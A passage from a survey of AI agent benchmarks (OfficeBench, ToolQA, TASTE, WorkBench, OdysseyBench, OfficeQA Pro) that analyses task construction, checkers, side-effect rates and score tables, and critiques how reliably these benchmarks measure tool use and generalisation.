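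ExpG could avoid some of the loss that comes from combining prompts, because nobody has to know in advance which tools a task will need. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to compare ExpG with a single prompt containing the guidance for every tool.

### Tasks that need several applications

Wang and colleagues treat the number of applications as a measure of difficulty, and their 2024 results support this. Alakuijala and colleagues' results show that the effect of the number of applications on difficulty depends on what the agent knows. The table gives the untrained Llama's success rates.

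| Prompt | One application (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task, documentation only | 29.0 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| Single-task, with best practices | 90.3 | 92.6 | 84.9 |
| Combined, documentation only | 29.0 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| Combined, with best practices | 78.5 | 87.7 | 78.5 |

With documentation alone, Llama was more than five times as likely to complete a one-application task as a three-application task. With best practices added, the gap nearly disappeared. The remaining difference, 90.3% versus 84.9%, is fewer than two tasks, since each group has only about 31.

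Suppose each application were a separate hurdle that the agent cleared 90.3% of the time. Its success rate on three-application tasks would then be

0.903³ ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

Llama's actual rate was 84.9%, so its failures did not accumulate in this way.

Many of the hints cover the harness's conventions, such as saving new files in the data folder, reading a spreadsheet before choosing a cell, and writing the contents into a Word file after creating it. An agent that doesn't know them has more chances to break one when a task involves several applications, so unfamiliarity with the harness probably caused much of the apparent difficulty of these tasks.

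With best practices, Llama scored 78.5% on both one-application and three-application tasks, even with the combined prompt, which didn't indicate which applications a task needed. The single-task prompt did indicate this, which may have made multi-application tasks too easy. An agent given documentation for only Excel, Calendar and Email can guess that it should use all three, and working that out is part of the planning these tasks are supposed to test.

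The number of applications still matters in other set-ups. Min and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Luna much weaker on three-application tasks, but they used a different harness and a different selection of tasks, so the two results don't conflict. Together, the results mean that the number of applications in a task is not a reliable measure of its difficulty for every agent.

The count also doesn't measure how much work each application involves. In one single-application task, the agent must calculate salaries after a year in which base pay rises by 5% and stock and bonus by 10%, round down the results and add them to a spreadsheet under a new heading. In a three-application task, it must copy a meeting agenda from a calendar into a spreadsheet and email it to a manager. The first task requires more calculation and gives the agent more chances to enter a wrong number, even though it uses fewer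 applications.

Counting tool calls may be more informative. Keren and colleagues divided customer-service tasks by the length of their reference solutions and found that agents' success rates were 13 to 20 points lower on those with long solutions. In two of their three domains, success rates were also 16 to 31 points lower on tasks where a high proportion of calls changed data instead of reading it.

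### The same tools on different data

If tasks share tools, practice on some of them should help with the others. Alakuijala and colleagues tested this on the four ToolQA sources that use identical tools. They trained agents on two sources and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all six possible pairs. The trained agents worked without documentation, while the untrained Llama had documentation for the relevant tools.

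| Source tested | Untrained Llama (%) | Trained on two other sources (%) | Change (points) | Trained on all six sources, round 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 64.4 | 63.8 | −0.6 | 84.7 |
| Airbnb | 50.3 | 76.7 | +26.4 | 89.5 |
| Flight | 49.4 | 46.1 | −3.3 | 92.2 |
| Coffee | 85.4 | 87.6 | +2.2 | 97.7 |

Alakuijala and colleagues conclude that skills such as loading and filtering a table carry over between sources. The small changes for Yelp, Flight and Coffee are consistent with this, because the trained agents had to remember how the tools work, while the untrained model could read the documentation. But only on Airbnb did training help much beyond making up for the missing documentation.

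Agents trained on two other sources scored 46.1% on the flight questions, half the score of an agent whose training included flight questions. All of these agents had used the filter tool before, but those without flight training had not learned what the flight table contains, which they need to know to filter it. The question about flight DL1575, for example, requires knowing how the table stores flight numbers and delays.

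A tool's documentation explains how to write a filter, but not which column answers the question or how the table records a value, so two tasks with the same tools can require quite different knowledge. In the 2023 ToolQA results, calls with wrong arguments were far more common than calls to nonexistent tools.

Airbnb questions are probably less demanding, since most of the easy ones are simple look-ups. The training sources may also matter. The two agents whose training included Yelp scored 82.4% and 77.8% on Airbnb, while the agent trained on flights and coffee scored 69.9%. Yelp and Airbnb both describe named places with features and reviews, so training on one may help an agent interpret the other. Three training pairs are too few to establish this.

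Alakuijala and colleagues give two conditions for practice to transfer well to new tasks. The first is that the ratio of distinct tools to tasks, *K*(*n*)/*n*, falls as the number of tasks *n* increases. Otherwise, each additional task tends to require a new tool, and the agent gets little practice with any of them. The second is that the trainers know which tools a training task doesn't need, so they can leave irrelevant documentation out of the teacher's prompt.

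Both benchmarks meet the first condition. The ToolQA agent trained on about 650 questions with nine tools, or 72 questions per tool. The OfficeBench agent trained on about 190 tasks with 20 tools, or nine to ten tasks per tool. Nobody has tested how low this ratio can go before transfer fails. The flight result shows that few tools and many tasks are not enough. The four table sources share four tools across hundreds of questions, yet training on two of them did not prepare an agent for questions about flights.

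### New combinations of familiar tools

An agent may know every tool and still fail when a task requires an unfamiliar combination of them. ToolBench's three generalisation splits, which Huang and colleagues list as instruction, tool and category, do not isolate this case. The instruction split mixes old and new combinations. The tool and category splits use new tools, so an agent could fail because of the tools rather than the combination.

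In 2023, Xu and colleagues measured how far test tasks depart from the combinations in the worked examples, and called this API complexity. They calculated it for their own benchmark, ToolBench, which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. The table shows six of its eight task groups. GPT-4 had worked examples and instructions in its prompt, and LLaMA-30B, an open model, had also been trained on templated tasks.

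| Task group | Functions available | API complexity | GPT-4 (%) | LLaMA-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cat API | 6 | 1.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| OpenWeather | 9 | 2.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Tabletop | 32 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 7.5 |
| Home Search | 15 | 7.3 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Google Sheets | 108 | 8.4 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
| Trip Booking | 20 | 11.1 | 99.2 | 85.8 |

API complexity does not predict these scores well. GPT-4 did best on Trip Booking, which has the highest complexity, and worst on Google Sheets. Xu and colleagues recognise that the complexity measure omits some kinds of difficulty, and they label Google Sheets and Tabletop as requiring "advanced reasoning". To change the price of beef in a spreadsheet, for instance, the agent must work out that the price is in cell C2. Outside those two groups, LLaMA's scores are somewhat lower where complexity is high.

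Xu and colleagues also tested new combinations of functions directly with Home Search, a simulated house search. None of the 100 test tasks used the same combination as any of the ten worked examples, yet the examples raised the success rates of open models by up to 79 points. This is an easy test because the search criteria do not depend on one another. An agent that can set a maximum price and a minimum number of bedrooms separately can also set both. In OfficeBench, by contrast, an agent may have to read a spreadsheet before it knows whom to email.

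### Building tasks from sequences of tools

In May 2026, Keren and colleagues introduced TASTE, a method that generates tasks from ordered sequences of tools. Benchmark builders usually write a scenario and then work out which calls would solve it. They tend to think of similar scenarios, so their tasks cover only a small part of what the tools can do. TASTE starts with the sequence and builds the scenario around it:

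1. A statistical model proposes sequences of tools.
2. A clustering program groups 2,000 of them by similarity and selects a representative sequence from each group.
3. A language model writes a scenario and database records for each selected sequence. An agent with partial hints then attempts the task, to check that it is solvable.
4. A language model makes the task harder without changing the reference sequence of calls.

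The model in the first step chooses each tool *t* based on the two tools before it, *c*. Another language model judges whether each complete sequence could occur in a realistic scenario. Let *S*⁺(*t* | *c*) be the smoothed frequency with which *t* follows *c* in plausible sequences, and *S*⁻(*t* | *c*) its frequency in implausible ones. TASTE then samples tools according to

*P*(*t* | *c*) ∝ (*S*⁺(*t* | *c*) / *S*⁻(*t* | *c*))ᵀ

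where the exponent *T* falls from 3 towards 1 during training. Suppose *T* is 1 and the last two calls looked up and cancelled a booking. If changing the booking has frequencies of 0.02 and 0.20, its ratio is 0.1. If sending a refund certificate has frequencies of 0.10 and 0.05, its ratio is 2, so TASTE is 20 times as likely to choose it. With this method, 86.7% of the sampled airline sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the tools were chosen at random.

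Keren and colleagues used TASTE to build τ^c-Bench, an extension of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. In both, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. The table shows how often Gemini-3-Flash solved a task in a single trial, with two different models playing the customer.

| Domain | τ²-Bench, Gemini as customer (%) | τ^c-Bench, Gemini as customer (%) | τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2 as customer (%) | τ^c-Bench, GPT-5.2 as customer (%) |
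|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 72 | 34 | 82 | 56 |
| Retail | 88 | 44 | 87 | 55 |
| Telecom | 90 | 55 | 94 | 61 |

Keren and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The starting range omits the 72% in the table, and the 0.28 is the rate at which the agent solved an airline task in all three trials. Its lowest single-trial score was 0.34.

Other models' scores fell less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by 11% of its original value in the airline and telecom domains and by 19% in retail. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 47% on both versions of the retail tasks when Gemini played the customer.

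### New combinations or deliberate hardening

TASTE gives the tasks in τ^c-Bench a wider range of tool sequences, but it also makes the tasks longer and their customers more difficult. Reference solutions for airline tasks grew from an average of 2.8 calls to 11.4. The number of distinct sequences of three consecutive tools in these solutions rose from 24 to 333, partly because longer solutions contain more such sequences.

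The last step of TASTE makes customers vague or misleading and adds confusing records to the database. In one airline task, the customer originally gives his booking numbers and asks for the $50 he is due. In the harder version, he tells the agent to find the bookings, offers a credit card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150. Both versions require the same sequence of tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of these changes.

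Keren and colleagues made this comparison with two agents in the airline and retail domains. Success rates were 36–55% lower on the hardened tasks. Hardening alone therefore had about as large an effect as Gemini-3-Flash's total fall in these domains, which was 50–53% with the same simulated customer. When GPT-5.2 rather than a Gemini model hardened the tasks, success rates fell by only 16–37%.

More evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Keren and colleagues tested four models on 24 original tasks, 50 new tasks built from sampled sequences, and hardened versions of those 50.

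| Model | Original tasks (%) | New tasks (%) | Hardened new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

Three of the four models did better on the new tasks than on the original ones, and the fourth did about as well. All four did much worse on the new tasks after hardening. The original and new tasks are separate sets, and each model attempted them only once, so small differences mean little. But if unfamiliar combinations were the main obstacle, the models should have struggled with the new tasks before hardening.

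TASTE's plain tasks may not test the hardest part of combining tools, which is working out what to do. In the customer-service version, the customer makes one explicit request at a time, in the order of the reference solution, so an agent can follow the requests without planning the whole sequence. OfficeBench demands more planning because it gives the agent a goal at the start and leaves it to choose the steps.

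## WorkBench and OdysseyBench: two other ways to build office tasks

Annotators wrote OfficeBench's tasks individually. WorkBench (2024) instead uses templates to create tasks such as cancelling meetings and reassigning customers. OdysseyBench (August 2025) spreads the details of OfficeBench's tasks across days of conversation and adds 302 tasks written by language models. Comparing the three benchmarks helps separate the difficulty of office work from difficulty that comes from how a benchmark is built.

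### Office tasks from templates

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates a company with five databases: a calendar of 300 events, a mailbox of 500 emails, records of 500 website visits, 200 customer records and a project board with 300 tasks. An agent has 26 tools for searching and changing the databases.

The team wrote 69 templates, and a program produced ten tasks from each, for a total of 690. Of the templates, 48 need tools from one domain, such as the calendar, and 21 need tools from several. Each template has three wordings. For example, "Cancel all future meetings with {name}" can become "{name} is leaving the company. Can you cancel all future meetings with them?"

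Many templates contain a condition. In one task, the agent must book a meeting with Sam if page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, and otherwise email Sam a given text. Changing a name or date can therefore change which tools the agent needs. This happens less often in ToolQA.

GPT-4 passed all ten tasks or failed all ten for only 15 of the 69 templates. Styles and colleagues take this as evidence that tasks from the same template are sufficiently diverse. But suppose such tasks were no more alike than tasks from different templates. GPT-4 passed 43% of tasks, so the chance of ten passes or ten failures would be

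0.43¹⁰ + 0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

We would then expect about 0.3 such templates, but there are 15. Tasks from the same WorkBench template are clearly related, even if an agent that solves one often fails another.

### Comparing the final databases with the expected state

Each template comes with a function that works out the correct final state of the databases. For the task "Cancel my next meeting with Nadia", the function finds that meeting, event 35, and removes it from the original calendar, leaving the other four databases unchanged. After the run, the checker compares all five databases with this expected state.

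GPT-4 deleted event 196 instead. The table shows how the checker would treat this and four other outcomes.

| What the agent does | Difference from the expected state | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes event 35 | None | Pass | No |
| Searches the wrong dates, tries again and deletes event 35 | None | Pass | No |
| Deletes nothing | Event 35 remains | Fail | No |
| Deletes event 196 | Event 35 remains, event 196 is missing | Fail | Yes |
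| Deletes both events | Event 196 is missing | Fail | Yes |

The last row is the kind of damage that the published OfficeBench dinner checker would miss. WorkBench catches it by comparing everything.

This method only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The templates therefore specify details such as the title of a meeting and the text of an email, and no task involves writing a summary or a report. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that only require finding information, because they would not change the databases.

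In 122 of WorkBench's 690 tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing, for example because the user has already met the person and no longer needs a meeting. An agent that did nothing would pass these tasks and score 17.7%. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, scored 16% when given all 26 tools. It passed 77% of the tasks that required no change and 2% of the others.

### Side effects in 2024

Styles and colleagues count a side effect whenever an agent changes the databases and the result does not match the expected state. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, had access to all the tools when it produced these results.

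| Domain | Tasks | Completed (%) | Side effects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website analytics | 120 | 39 | 54 |
| Calendar | 110 | 65 | 22 |
| Customer records | 80 | 23 | 6 |
| Email | 90 | 48 | 6 |
| Project management | 80 | 39 | 4 |
| Several domains | 210 | 40 | 29 |
| All | 690 | 43 | about 24 |

The total for side effects is calculated from the domain rates. A later paper by two members of the team gives 26%.

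Some of these errors would matter in a real office, as when GPT-4 was asked to forward emails to Fatima and invented the address `fatima@example.com` instead of looking up the real one. Other side effects were much less serious. About 40% of them occurred in website analytics, where the agent often plotted a chart for the wrong period. The team's definition also covers unfinished work, such as cancelling only four of the seven meetings the agent was asked to cancel. The measure is therefore better read as a rate of incorrect changes than of harm.

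Tasks that needed several domains were only slightly harder for GPT-4, which completed 40% of them, compared with an average of 43% for single-domain tasks. In OfficeBench, by contrast, GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, did far worse on three-application tasks than on the others.

### Current scores on WorkBench

By June 2026, the best models had almost solved WorkBench. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version. The table shows the results for five of them and the original result for GPT-4. The last column is calculated from the other two.

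| Model | Completed (%) | Side effects (%) | Failures with a side effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original 2024 test) | 43 | 26 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3 | 38.7 | 56 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 15.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 3.9 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7 | 1.9 | 81 |

Better models account for only part of the rise from 43% to 97.7%. In 2024, GPT-4 often failed because it left out a keyword that the harness required before each action. Letting it retry after this mistake raised its score to 49%, and correcting the benchmark raised it further to 57%. In the 2026 tests, models called tools through a structured interface, so they could not make this formatting error.

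The corrections affected about 14% of the tasks. Some prompts used "more than" when the expected outcome was for "less than". In another case, a model that copied an email's text exactly as displayed failed all ten tasks of that kind, because the checker treated line breaks differently. As in ToolQA, one mistake spoiled every task made from the same pattern.

Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety improve together on WorkBench. This is partly arithmetic, because only a failed task can have a side effect, so a model that fails 2.3% of tasks cannot have a side-effect rate above 2.3%. Their figures seem to contradict their claim that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". Claude Fable 5 failed 16 tasks and changed something incorrectly in 13 of them, though some of those changes may have been trivial.

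Some of the remaining mistakes are simple. Most of the search tools return no more than five results, and some agents treat a list of five events as complete. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth in one figure with the raw value of another. Other failures are more debatable. One agent was told to schedule a meeting if Dmitri had overdue tasks, and it failed because it counted tasks due that day as overdue.

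Models may also have seen the tasks in training. WorkBench has been public since 2024 and has no private test set, so Styles and Miller describe the improvement over time as an upper bound on real progress.

### Details scattered through conversations

OfficeBench tasks normally include all the instructions an agent needs. *OdysseyBench* is designed to test whether an agent can collect those instructions from earlier conversations. The agent receives a vague request and a record of conversations between the user and an assistant spanning at least five days.

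Suppose the original task is to add Bob's exam score of 98 to a particular spreadsheet. The new request might be simply to update Bob's results. His score could come up in Monday's conversation and the file's name in Wednesday's, amid unrelated chat. The assistant in the record acknowledges each instruction but never carries it out, so the agent must do all the work.

The first part of the benchmark, OdysseyBench+, reuses all 300 OfficeBench tasks. GPT-4.1 splits each task into smaller instructions and writes them into a conversation. A second copy of GPT-4.1 checks that the conversation is realistic and preserves every detail, and sends back comments if the conversation falls short. This cycle repeats up to five times.

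The second part, OdysseyBench-Neo, contains 302 new tasks in the same simulated office. A group of GPT-4.1 agents produces them in four steps:

1. One agent plans the task.
2. Others explore the files, emails and calendars for material.
3. Another writes the task, the vague request, the detailed instructions and the checks.
4. Another spreads the instructions over five days of conversation.

### How the team verified the tasks

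For the new tasks, the team first discarded any whose checks did not use the existing checking functions. It then had OpenAI's o3 attempt each task twice, once with the full description and once with the vague request and detailed instructions. A task passed this stage only if o3 succeeded both times. Three people reviewed the results and deliberately kept some sound tasks that o3 could not solve. Human testers later passed 91.4% of a small sample, which matches 32 out of 35.

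Five copies of GPT-4.1 also judged, by majority vote, whether the request and conversation in each part's tasks contained everything needed, and whether the request left out details that should appear only in the conversation. On OdysseyBench-Neo, 83.8% of tasks met both conditions. On OdysseyBench+, 72.7% did, and 18.7% lacked necessary information. Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the conversations, its judgements are not independent.

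The reviewers may have repaired some of these tasks, but they do not seem to have removed any, since OdysseyBench+ has the same number of tasks in each category as OfficeBench. OdysseyBench+ therefore probably still includes the 14 OfficeBench tasks that Alakuijala and colleagues found impossible to repair.

### Results by number of applications

The table shows pass rates for five of the ten models in *OdysseyBench* when they received the whole conversation.

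| Model | OdysseyBench+, one application (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | All (%) | OdysseyBench-Neo, one application (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 68.3 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 66.3 | 25.9 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 35.7 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 47.4 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8 | 47.4 | 20.5 | 39.3 | 78.3 | 60.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
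| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 42.1 | 15.2 | 33.7 | 75.0 | 47.9 | 45.6 | 52.0 |

OdysseyBench concludes that coordinating information across applications is a significant challenge for current models. But the very low scores on three-application tasks in OdysseyBench+ seem to come mainly from the original OfficeBench tasks. GPT-4o was tested on both benchmarks, so its results show the effect of adding the conversations.

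| Applications | GPT-4o on OfficeBench (%) | GPT-4o on OdysseyBench+ (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64.5 | 47.3 | 27 |
| Two | 60.0 | 42.1 | 30 |
| Three | 21.4 | 15.2 | 29 |

Scattering the details reduced GPT-4o's success by nearly the same proportion in each category, so there is no sign that the conversations made three-application tasks especially hard. The comparison is rough because the tests took place about a year apart and may have used different prompts.

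Results on OdysseyBench-Neo support this view. GPT-4o scored only about two points lower on three-application tasks than on two-application tasks, and o3 less than two points lower. This suggests that something particular to the OfficeBench tasks, such as faulty instructions or checks with many conditions, partly explains the sharp drop there. Selection may also contribute to the difference, because testing the new tasks with o3 would have removed many of the hardest ones. This testing also gave o3 an advantage over the other models on OdysseyBench-Neo.

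OdysseyBench's tasks are long mainly because of their conversations. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* points out that they usually take a modest number of actions, and the average in both parts of the benchmark is about ten. The conversations average only about 3,500 tokens in OdysseyBench+ and 5,200 in OdysseyBench-Neo, so they fit easily in the context of the models tested.

### Comparing ways to remember a conversation

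An assistant that has worked with someone for a year could not reread every conversation before each task, so OdysseyBench compared giving GPT-4o the full record with giving it selected parts. A search program chose the parts closest in meaning to the request, either from the original messages or from summaries.

| What GPT-4o received | OdysseyBench+ (%) | Tokens | OdysseyBench-Neo (%) | Tokens |
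|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 33.7 | 8,000 | 52.0 | 6,700 |
| 25 original messages | 28.3 | 370 | 26.5 | 450 |
| Summaries of 5 sessions | 24.0 | 290 | 53.6 | 2,200 |
| 25 summaries of related passages | 33.3 | 600 | 56.3 | 1,360 |

Individual messages worked badly on OdysseyBench-Neo, probably because a message such as "yes, use that file" means little by itself. Summaries of related passages matched the full conversation with far fewer tokens. This agrees with Min and colleagues, who found that a careful summary can replace most of an agent's history on OfficeBench. The summaries' lead of about four points on OdysseyBench-Neo is only 13 tasks, too few to show that they are better.

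Agents given summaries of five sessions did well on OdysseyBench-Neo and poorly on OdysseyBench+, but the two tests have conversations of different lengths. A conversation in OdysseyBench-Neo has about five sessions, so the agent received a summary of everything. Conversations in OdysseyBench+ average 28 sessions, so the search program had to find the right five.

One set of published figures is probably wrong. With 5 or 10 passage summaries, the paper reports the same results for OdysseyBench+ and OdysseyBench-Neo, including a 30.11% pass rate on one-application tasks. That rate equals 28 of the 93 one-application tasks in OdysseyBench+, but it doesn't match any whole number of the 60 in OdysseyBench-Neo. The figures for 25 summaries do not have this problem.

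### How the three benchmarks compare

| | OfficeBench | WorkBench | OdysseyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of tasks | 300 tasks, many of them extensions of others | 690 tasks from 69 templates | 300 OfficeBench tasks and 302 new ones |
| Work of writing | People write each task and choose its checks | People write each template and a function for the expected outcome | Models write the conversations and new tasks, and people review them |
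| What the checks cover | Anything from a file's name to its full contents | All five databases | Selected contents of files, emails and calendars |
| What a new task tests | Usually a new job with known tools | Usually new values, which may lead to different steps | The same or a new job, with instructions to find first |

WorkBench produces the most tasks per piece of human work. As with ToolQA, though, researchers would need to hold out whole templates to test agents on new kinds of request.

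WorkBench's checks are the most thorough of the three at detecting unwanted changes, but agents can easily fail them for the wrong reason, as GPT-4's eight-point gain from the corrections shows. OdysseyBench-Neo's checks can instead pass a bad summary. Its task-writing instructions tell the model to check a written summary for a few important keywords, and a summary could contain those words and still be misleading.

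Using a model to write tasks saves labour, but the tasks still need checking and can be less varied. The OdysseyBench-Neo generator had to choose from existing checking functions, so it could only write tasks that those functions could mark.

OdysseyBench+ also should not be used to test how an agent trained on OfficeBench handles new tasks, because the agent would already have practised the underlying jobs. Only the search for instructions would be new. None of the four senses of generalisation described earlier covers this change, since the values, job and tools can all stay the same.

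### Office benchmarks in 2026

Three benchmarks from 2026 are harder for the best models than WorkBench, and each takes its tasks from a different source.

*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, a test of office skills for people. A program awards points for 7,118 details in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, such as whether a phrase has the right font. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, earned 68.8% of the points, while solutions that exam candidates had shared online earned 95.5%. Codex's code ran without errors 99% of the time. Most of the lost points came from details such as the wrong colour, chart layout or animation setting, which a keyword check would not detect.

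*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has 50 office tasks based on business scenarios, with deliberately incomplete requests. In one, the agent calculates how fully a hospital uses its beds from a list of wards, an admissions log and a policy table. Each score combines rule checks, which count for 70–95%, with a language model's judgement of quality. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 86.1 out of 100, using the Claude Code harness. With Tencent's own harness it scored 82.0, slightly below Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.4. The scores include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of tasks completed.

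*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 406 tasks drawn from the simulated work of 23 organisations, whose staff were played by language models. An agent starts with an average of 45 files and passes a task only if it meets every required criterion. The best model in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, passed 74.4% of the tasks and missed at least one critical requirement in 20.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5%, although it had passed 82.1% of the cleaned OfficeBench tasks in the tests by Min and colleagues. The harnesses differ, but the gap is large enough to show that success on OfficeBench's short tasks doesn't carry over reliably to work with many files and strict requirements.

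## OfficeQA Pro: retrieval from a large document archive

Zhuang and colleagues built ToolQA to test whether an agent can find and calculate an answer it does not already know. In March 2026, the software company Databricks released *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of the same ability. It consists of 133 questions about an archive of government reports, many of them scans of paper documents. Agents have no database to query, so they first have to find the right table in about 89,000 pages.

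### The archive and the questions

The reports are US Treasury Bulletins, which cover the government's income, spending and debt. The Treasury published them monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Each has 100 to 200 pages, and together they contain more than 26 million numbers. Issues published before 1996 are scans. Many of the files came with machine-read text, but the team removed it because it was inaccurate, so agents have to read the pages themselves or use a parser, a program that turns a page into text and tables.

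Databricks wanted a test that resembled its customers' work, which often involves answering questions from a large collection of private documents. The bulletins are public but present similar difficulties, such as tables with nested headings, changing units and figures that later issues revise. According to *Introducing OfficeQA*, Databricks' announcement of the first version in late 2025, the questions were meant to be hard because they require care and time, not expert knowledge. Each also needed a single correct answer that a program could check.

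Annotators wrote the questions and answers by hand while searching the bulletins. The team then tried to remove any question that a model could answer from memory or with a web search. One such question asked for a statistical comparison of Treasury bond interest rates during and after the Second World War. A model had memorised the rates and calculated the result correctly.

This left 246 questions, which the team gave to two agents, one based on GPT-5.1 and one on Claude Opus 4.5. Both agents answered the same 113 correctly. The other 133, which at least one agent got wrong, make up OfficeQA Pro. This selection lowers the scores of those two models, so a newer model's lead over them on this set probably overstates the improvement.

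### How exact an answer has to be

The checker measures how far a numerical answer is from the correct one:

relative error = |agent's answer − correct answer| ÷ |correct answer|

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accept only answers with an error of 0%. If the correct answer is 5.2 million and the agent submits 5.1 million, the error is 1.9% and the answer is marked wrong. Databricks justifies this rule by pointing out that an invoice number off by one can be as harmful as one that is completely wrong.

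Other researchers use different scoring rules, so their scores are not directly comparable. The version of *OfficeQA* for EvalScope, another testing program, accepts errors of up to 1% by default. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) reports exact matches after putting answers into a standard format.

A small reading error can have a large effect on the answer. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a later benchmark on scanned financial records, includes a question about how much a group of State Department appropriations changed between 1923 and 1924. They fell by $26,840.92, from $8,768,393.16 to $8,741,552.24. In 7 of 30 attempts, the agent's total for 1923 was $90,000 (about 1%) too low, so it reported a rise of $63,159.08.

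### One question from search to calculation

One published question asks for total US spending on national defence in calendar year 1940, in millions of dollars. The correct answer is 2,602.

The agent first needs to find the right bulletin. Figures for December 1940 could not appear before early 1941, so it might search the January 1941 issue. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which uses the same archive, gives an example in which `grep`, a standard command for finding text in files, is used to search that issue for "national defense". The command prints every line containing the phrase, with two lines of context on each side. The agent then has to open the surrounding table to see what the numbers mean.

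The February 1941 bulletin, published by the Treasury Department (1941), also has the necessary table. Its national defence column lists fiscal years first and then months. The entry for fiscal 1940 is 1,559, but that year ran from July 1939 to June 1940. For the calendar year, the agent has to add the twelve monthly figures:

132 + 129 + 143 + 159 + 154 + 153 + 177 + 200 + 219 + 287 + 376 + 473 = 2,602

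The machine-read text of that issue shows why parsing matters. The column heading appears as "Rational defsnse", 143 as "1H3" and 473 as "»73", and the unit is given as billions instead of millions. A search for "national defense" would miss the heading.

Unlike this question, some depend on revised figures. One asks for the total public debt held by government accounts at the end of each fiscal year from 2005 to 2009. An agent took its figures from the June 2010 bulletin, although the September issue had revised them. Its answer was wrong by $21 million, an error small enough to pass with a 1% tolerance.

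If the Treasury's figures were in a ToolQA database, the tools would do much of this work.

| Step | In OfficeQA Pro | With ToolQA's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Search hundreds of bulletins | Load one of a few named tables |
| Read the table | Match each number to its row, column and unit | Filter by column and read the value |
| Handle revisions | Check later issues for newer figures | Usually unnecessary, because the table has one version of each record |
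| Interpret the question | Distinguish calendar years from fiscal years | Still up to the agent, as with flight delays |
| Calculate | Add the figures, usually in Python | Use the calculator, SQL or Python |

ToolQA therefore mainly tests the last two steps and whether the agent writes the filter correctly. An agent can do all of this well and still fail in an archive where it has to build the table itself.

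### Results with and without the archive

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested three models under several conditions. In the first five rows of the table, the models answered without an agent harness. In the last row, they worked as agents that could search the files and the web and run Python.

| What the model had | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
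| Web search | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| The right pages, as PDFs | 37.6 | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| The right pages, parsed | 50.4 | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| The right pages, parsed, and web search | 57.1 | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| The whole archive, parsed, as an agent | 57.1 | 51.1 | 42.9 |

No model answered more than three of the 133 questions from memory, so the filtering worked well for these models. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 15, but the other two answered only four each, even though the bulletins are online.

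Finding the right pages is only part of the difficulty, since the models still failed 44–62% of the questions when given those pages as PDFs. Claude Opus 4.6 did as well searching the whole archive as an agent as it did with the right pages and web search but no other tools. As an agent it could calculate in Python, which probably made up for the extra work of searching.

The team also tested each model in its developer's own agent harness. Given the whole archive as PDFs, these agents averaged 34.1%, and the best scored 48.1%. Parsing the archive in advance raised the best score to 56.4% and cut the average time per question from 23.6 minutes to 3.9. When the agents received only the right pages, already parsed, the best score was 66.9%. Having to find the pages therefore lowered the best score by about ten points. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong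 formula.

People found the questions hard too. Three annotators who had helped to write the benchmark each attempted 30 questions from the full set of 246, excluding any they had written or reviewed. They scored 34.6% with the whole archive, while the agents averaged 50.0% with the same PDFs. When given the right pages, the annotators still scored only 51.1%. Their most common mistake was to choose a similar but wrong figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing debt. Some also gave the answer in the wrong unit. So the benchmark partly measures attention to fine distinctions and exact instructions, which matter in financial work but are not retrieval skills.

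### The effect of parsing and search

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared parsers by changing only the text the agent searched. The scores are averages across the three models.

| Parser | Success rate (%) | Cost of parsing the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks' ai_parse_document | 50.4 | $178 |
| Docling | 38.4 | Open-source software |
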